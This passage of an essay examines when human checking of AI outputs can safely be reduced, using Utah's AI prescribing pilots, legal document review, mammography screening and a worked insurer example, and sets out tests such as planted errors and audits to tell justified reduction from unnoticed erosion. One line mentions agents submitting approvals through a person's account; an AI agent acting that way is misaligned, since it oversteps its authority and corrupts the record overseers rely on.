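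Utah had started a similar pilot in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Accounts of its review stages differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* defines the stages by number of patients, while the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* defines them by number of renewals in each drug class. The last row below applies the rule of three, assuming physicians would notice any error and find none.

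| | Nolla Health (new prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each one first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients, or first 250 renewals in each drug class |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | Random sample of about 10% |
| Highest plausible error rate after a clean record | 3% after 100, 0.6% after 500 | 1.2% after 250, 0.24% after 1,250 |

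Doctronic's AI can renew 192 drugs, so it matters a great deal whether Doctronic counts patients or counts renewals within each drug class. If the first 250 patients each renewed one drug, physicians would see an average of only 1.3 renewals per drug and might never see some drugs. Counting by class would provide much better evidence about the less common drugs.

A clean record is also unlikely. If physicians disagree with 4% of Nolla's prescriptions, the chance that they approve 100 in a row is less than 2%. Some disagreements will be matters of taste, and others may be dangerous. Factory batches have to pass inspection, but the published stages are based on the number of patients, so a reader can't tell how many errors would stop the AI from moving to the next stage.

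Five hundred patients are also too few to reveal much about rare harm. If the AI gives one patient in 1,000 a treatment that is unsafe for them, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will receive one. That may be acceptable for mild acne and a short list of creams, but 500 patients would be a poor basis for extending the AI to stronger drugs.

Doctronic's evidence before its prescription-renewal pilot came partly from a different task, urgent care. Its proposal cited a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Renewing a long-term prescription requires other skills, such as noticing that a patient's condition has changed.

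Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant figures from the pilot itself. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a physician wanted more information before approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% is a generous measure because only one of the two physicians had to agree with the AI. The second physician overruled the first in about 6% of all cases. If the first was right to hesitate in half of those, about 6% of the renewals would be doubtful instead of 3%.

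Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state on 20 April with concerns about the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and declined to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found that Doctronic's system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that physicians were still overseeing it. That is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it doesn't show that the AI would be safe in the later stages, because the results, like Tesla's crash statistics, reflect the combined performance of the AI and its human supervisors.

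The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report monthly on how often physicians agreed with the AI, and to report any harm the company learns of. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, Utah can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the exemption ends if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. These powers could stop the pilot, but someone first has to decide that the results are bad enough.

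The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which contains Nolla's terms, lets the parties change the safety protocol if they all sign. They could use this to restore physician approval or to loosen review further. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned about such changes in the Doctronic pilot. TechTarget reported her saying that once people have accepted an AI system, its supplier may be able to alter it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

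### Documents that lawyers leave unread

In a US lawsuit, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents the other side requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels and sorts the rest. People then read the documents the software classifies as likely relevant and leave most of the others unread.

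In 2011, Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, gave courts a reason to accept technology-assisted document review. They compared its results with those of manual review on the same collection of documents. The best technology-assisted reviews did at least as well overall, even though people had to read only about 2% of the documents.

In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved computer-assisted document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a case with more than three million documents. In 2015 he wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that courts would clearly allow a party to use it. England's High Court approved it the following year in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*.

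Under the plan in *Da Silva Moore*, lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had discarded and see how many were relevant. This is called an elusion test, because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the search.

Suppose the insurer is sued over its garage letters. Software sorts a million documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read 2,400 of the discarded documents and find that 12, or 0.5%, are relevant, which suggests that the discarded pile contains about 4,500 relevant documents. If the software found 18,000 others, it caught 80% of the relevant documents. If it found only 1,500, it caught 25%. The 0.5% rate is the same in both cases, so a court also needs to know how many relevant documents the software found.

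The lawyers should also look at what the 12 documents contain, because one email in which a manager admits knowing that the letters were wrong matters much more than twelve copies of a meeting invitation.

If the software in *Da Silva Moore* was still making odd choices, Peck expected the parties to agree on more rounds of training. If they could not agree, they could return to court, where he might order more. Either way, lawyers would not have gone back to read all three million documents. The other side has a strong interest in finding missing evidence, so it can push for more training in a way that the insurer's customers usually can't.

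Lawyers can make the same case for language models, which sort documents by following written instructions and may need few or no labelled examples. An elusion test works for any sorting method because people check a sample of the discarded documents. A small change to the instructions or a new version of the model can change how documents are sorted, so the lawyers need to draw the sample after the final run. If they use mistakes found in the sample to improve the instructions, they need a fresh sample to test the revised instructions. People should judge the sample, since a second language model might miss the same documents as the first.

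### What happens after a bad result

Each of the four reductions has a written rule, and people still examine some of the work afterwards. The reductions differ in the evidence behind them and in what happens when problems appear.

| | Evidence for checking less | Rule for checking less | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory sampling | Ten or more good batches with few defects | Take smaller samples or skip some batches | One failed batch restores normal inspection automatically |
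| MASAI | A randomized trial with a limit set in advance | Use one reader unless the risk score is high | A high score adds a reader for that scan, but managers must decide whether to restore two readers for all |
| Utah pilots | Company data, outside review and early cases | Review after issue, then only a sample | The state can demand changes or end the pilot |
| Legal review | A sample of discarded documents | Leave the rest of the discarded documents unread | The parties can agree to more work, or a judge can order it |

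MASAI has the best evidence that reducing review was safe, because it compared women whose scans had less human review with similar women whose scans had the usual amount. But the trial ended in 2022, so it can't detect a faulty software update in 2027. Factory sampling offers the best protection if conditions change later, though ten good batches don't show what happens to customers when inspectors check less.

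Restoring checks automatically is also much easier in some settings than others. If the insurer goes from reduced to normal inspection, its reviewers read 30 more letters the next day, which takes three hours at six minutes each. If a screening program goes back to two readers for every scan, it needs about 80% more readings than under the MASAI method. Breast radiologists are already scarce, so a program that relies on single reading may have nobody to do the extra readings.

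## How can justified reduction be told from unnoticed erosion?

Suppose the insurer has two claims teams, one for cars and one for homes. Each sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters a month and has people read a random 1,000 of them. Last month each team found two errors. The complaints desk can correct up to 50 wrong letters a month from each team before any policyholder suffers serious harm.

The two monthly reports look the same. The table adds the figures that neither team can see in its report.

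| | Car team | Home team |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*q*) | 0.25% | 1% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong letters before review | 25 | 100 |
| Errors found in 1,000 letters | 2 | 2 |
| Escaped errors | 23 | 98 |

The car team still has a safety margin, while the home team lets through almost twice as many wrong letters as the complaints desk can handle. An outsider can usually tell such teams apart by asking five questions:

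1. Did someone decide to check less, or did it just happen?
2. Does the error estimate come from an independent audit, or from the check that people loosened?
3. Does the record cover the present AI, the present work and the present stakes?
4. Would a stated result restore fuller checking, and could people still do it?
5. Do those who bear the cost of escaped errors have a say?

### Did anyone decide?

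In March the car team's manager signed a one-page note lowering the sampling rate to 10%. The note gave the estimated error rate, the evidence for it and the limit of 50 wrong letters. The home team's rate also fell to 10%, but nobody on the team chose that figure. The workload grew, some reviewers left, and new staff assumed the team had always read one letter in ten.

A decision to reduce review lets other people check the results against a set limit, though it doesn't make the reduction safe. If the car team lets through 60 wrong letters, an auditor can point to the limit it broke. The home team set no limit and can only compare its review with last month's, so a series of small cuts can go unnoticed.

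### Where does the error rate come from?

The rate at which reviewers find errors is the AI's error rate times the share of errors they catch (*q* × *d*). That is 0.2% for both teams, so a good AI with careful reviewers and a worse AI with careless ones produce the same count. The home team's leader overlooks this in reasoning that two errors found in 1,000 letters means 20 in 10,000, well under 50.

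The car team got its estimate from a separate audit. Before the cut, auditors from another department compared 4,000 random letters with the policies and found nine errors. They had also caught 95 of 100 errors that a colleague had planted, so the best estimate of *q* is about 0.24%. Allowing for chance in the audit, *q* is probably below about 0.41%, which would mean at most about 41 wrong letters a month even if nobody read any. The audit took about 670 hours at ten minutes a letter, and the cut saves 900 hours every month.

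### Planting errors to measure detection

Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a basis for paying reviewers, but an insurer can also use them to measure *d*. Someone puts a mistake into each of 50 correct letters, such as a promise to cover an excluded garage, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. The car team should catch about 40 and the home team about 10. With only 50 planted errors, the home team's true detection rate could be from about 10% to 34%, but even 34% would be alarming.

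Planting errors can make reviewers look better than they are, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting 50 errors among one month's 1,000 letters would raise the share of wrong letters from 1% to nearly 6%, while spreading them over a year's letters would raise it only to about 1.4%. Reviewers may also warn each other that a test is under way.

A more basic limit is that people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. If nobody has noticed that the AI has started relying on policies that customers have since changed, no planted letter will contain that mistake. The test also doesn't count the correct letters that reviewers spoil, and a high *d* doesn't catch errors in the 9,000 letters nobody reads.

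Few rules require anything like this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Both of the insurer's teams could tick a box saying that a trained person reviews a sample, but planting errors would show the difference between them at modest cost.

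### Does the record match today's work?

The car team's audit covered the AI version it still uses, and the manager's note requires a new audit after any update. The team sends letters to acknowledge claims and ask for photographs, and a separate group reads every refusal.

The home team's confidence comes from two years of full review, when an earlier version of the AI wrote only routine letters. Last summer the team began using a new version and let it write refusals too. The old record is genuine, but it is weak evidence about the new version and no evidence about refusals. This is easy to miss when checks have declined without anyone deciding to reduce them, because nobody has had to write down what the record covers.

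### What would bring the checks back?

The car team will go back to reading every letter if its monthly sample contains six or more errors. At the current error rate, that would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the AI's error rate rose to 1%, reviewers would find about eight errors a month, and the team would return to full review in about 81% of months. Factories use similar rules when they reduce inspection.

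The same rule would be almost useless to the home team. Its AI is already wrong 1% of the time, but its reviewers find only about two errors a month, so they would rarely reach six. A trigger like this works only if someone keeps measuring *d*.

It also needs about eight reviewers to read all 10,000 letters. The car team's former reviewers now phone customers, but each still spends a day a month reading letters, so they could return quickly without much retraining. The home team would have to recruit reviewers first.

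### Who pays for the errors that escape?

Suppose a wrong letter takes up one hour of the insurer's staff time and 19 hours of the policyholder's time in phone calls and paperwork. A careful six-minute reading catches 80% of errors, and each repair takes ten minutes. The break-even error rate is then 15% if the insurer counts only its own hour and about 0.6% if it counts all 20. The home team's AI is wrong 1% of the time, so checking its letters is worthwhile only if the insurer counts the policyholder's time.

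A company can therefore measure everything correctly, decide openly and still cut review in a way its customers would reject. One remedy would be to let a panel of policyholders see the audit and help set the limit of 50. Whether customers would accept the cut is partly a question of fairness, and their objection wouldn't prove that checking has slipped unnoticed. But customers also know about errors that reviewers missed, so listening to them improves the evidence.

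### What the law counts as review

Under EU and UK data protection law, it matters whether a person was really involved in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing." Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review." The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender may therefore still be subject to Article 22 even if an employee signs off on whatever the score implies.

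In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention," according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. Uber said its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

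The UK now has its own version in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains this phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organization should keep a record of it.

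*Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on recruitment, gives an example of rubber-stamping. Software scores job applicants red, amber or green, and a manager is trained to review them all. In practice, the manager looks properly at the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. Most employers the ICO spoke to thought their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise. This is a reason to be careful with the statistic in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that 84% of organizations using AI say they check its output.

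EPIC, a US privacy group, objected that the ICO's draft guidance could leave a loophole for a person who presses a button while the system makes the real decision. The draft rules out token review, but it is harder to prove from an approval log that a review was token.

The EU AI Act deals with inattention more directly, but it doesn't require much. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers who are aware of the bias can still fall into it, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

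These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

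### Can legal review shrink as evidence builds?

Under the ICO's draft, a good track record doesn't reduce the review that a significant decision needs. The criteria apply to every decision, and the ICO says ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient" because some decisions would get no check. The same reasoning would apply to a planned 10% sample. If the home team reads one refusal in ten, the other nine are solely automated, however rarely the AI is wrong. Checking a decision afterwards doesn't count either, so the later stages of Utah's prescription pilots would probably fail this standard.

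A UK insurer can still choose to read only one refusal in ten, because UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions if the company tells customers about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, whatever its error rate, the insurer would need the customer's explicit consent, a law that authorizes the decision or a contract that makes it necessary.

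The UK safeguards give affected people a say, but only after the decision and one case at a time. They do little for a customer who believes a wrongful refusal was correct. EPIC also argues that the ICO underestimates how much time people lose fighting unfair or inaccurate decisions.

Article 14 is more flexible. It requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use," and a company could reasonably argue that strong evidence of a low error rate reduces the risk. The article doesn't set a sampling rate or mention track records. But where it requires two people to verify a biometric match, even a perfect record would not remove the second check.

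Some of this may change. In August 2026, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* described the ICO guidance as still a draft and said that a code would follow, which courts must take into account. The European Commission had proposed changing Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that the Council later failed to agree on a text.

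### A signed memo and an unwritten habit

A manager can make unnoticed erosion look like a justified reduction by approving it afterward. Suppose the home team's leader hears about the five questions and writes a memo adopting a 10% sampling rate, citing two errors per 1,000 letters. The team can now point to a decision, a date and an error rate, but an auditor should notice that it was already reading only 10% of letters before the memo, and that the error rate came from the loosened check. Even a record of who approved something can mislead, as it did when agents submitted approvals through Manji's account. A single test with planted errors is therefore stronger evidence than well-written answers to all five questions.

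The opposite mistake is to condemn good judgment because nobody wrote it down. A claims handler with 20 years' experience might skim requests for photographs and compare every refusal with the policy. Nobody approved this, and the handler hasn't said what result would change it, but it may use time better than any rule the manager could write. Suppose the insurer plants 20 errors in each kind of letter, and the handler catches 19 in the refusals and four in the photo requests. The overall detection rate is 57.5%, but 16 of the 17 missed errors are in photo requests, where they do little harm.

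Requiring permission for each shortcut would probably waste the handler's time and might make the reviews worse. But a new colleague who copies the handler's speed may not know which letters to slow down for, so the insurer should write down the habit after testing it.

The lack of a decision to reduce review is a reason to measure the error rate, but it proves little by itself. I would put the most weight on where the error estimate comes from, because a team that counts only the errors its own loosened review finds can't tell whether the reduction was justified or was unnoticed erosion.

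Small organizations may not be able to pass the test, however careful they are. A broker that sends 200 letters a month would need 20 months to collect the 4,000 that the car team's auditors read, and its supplier would probably have updated the AI several times by then. The broker can't show that reading fewer letters is safe, but reading all 200 takes only 20 hours a month.
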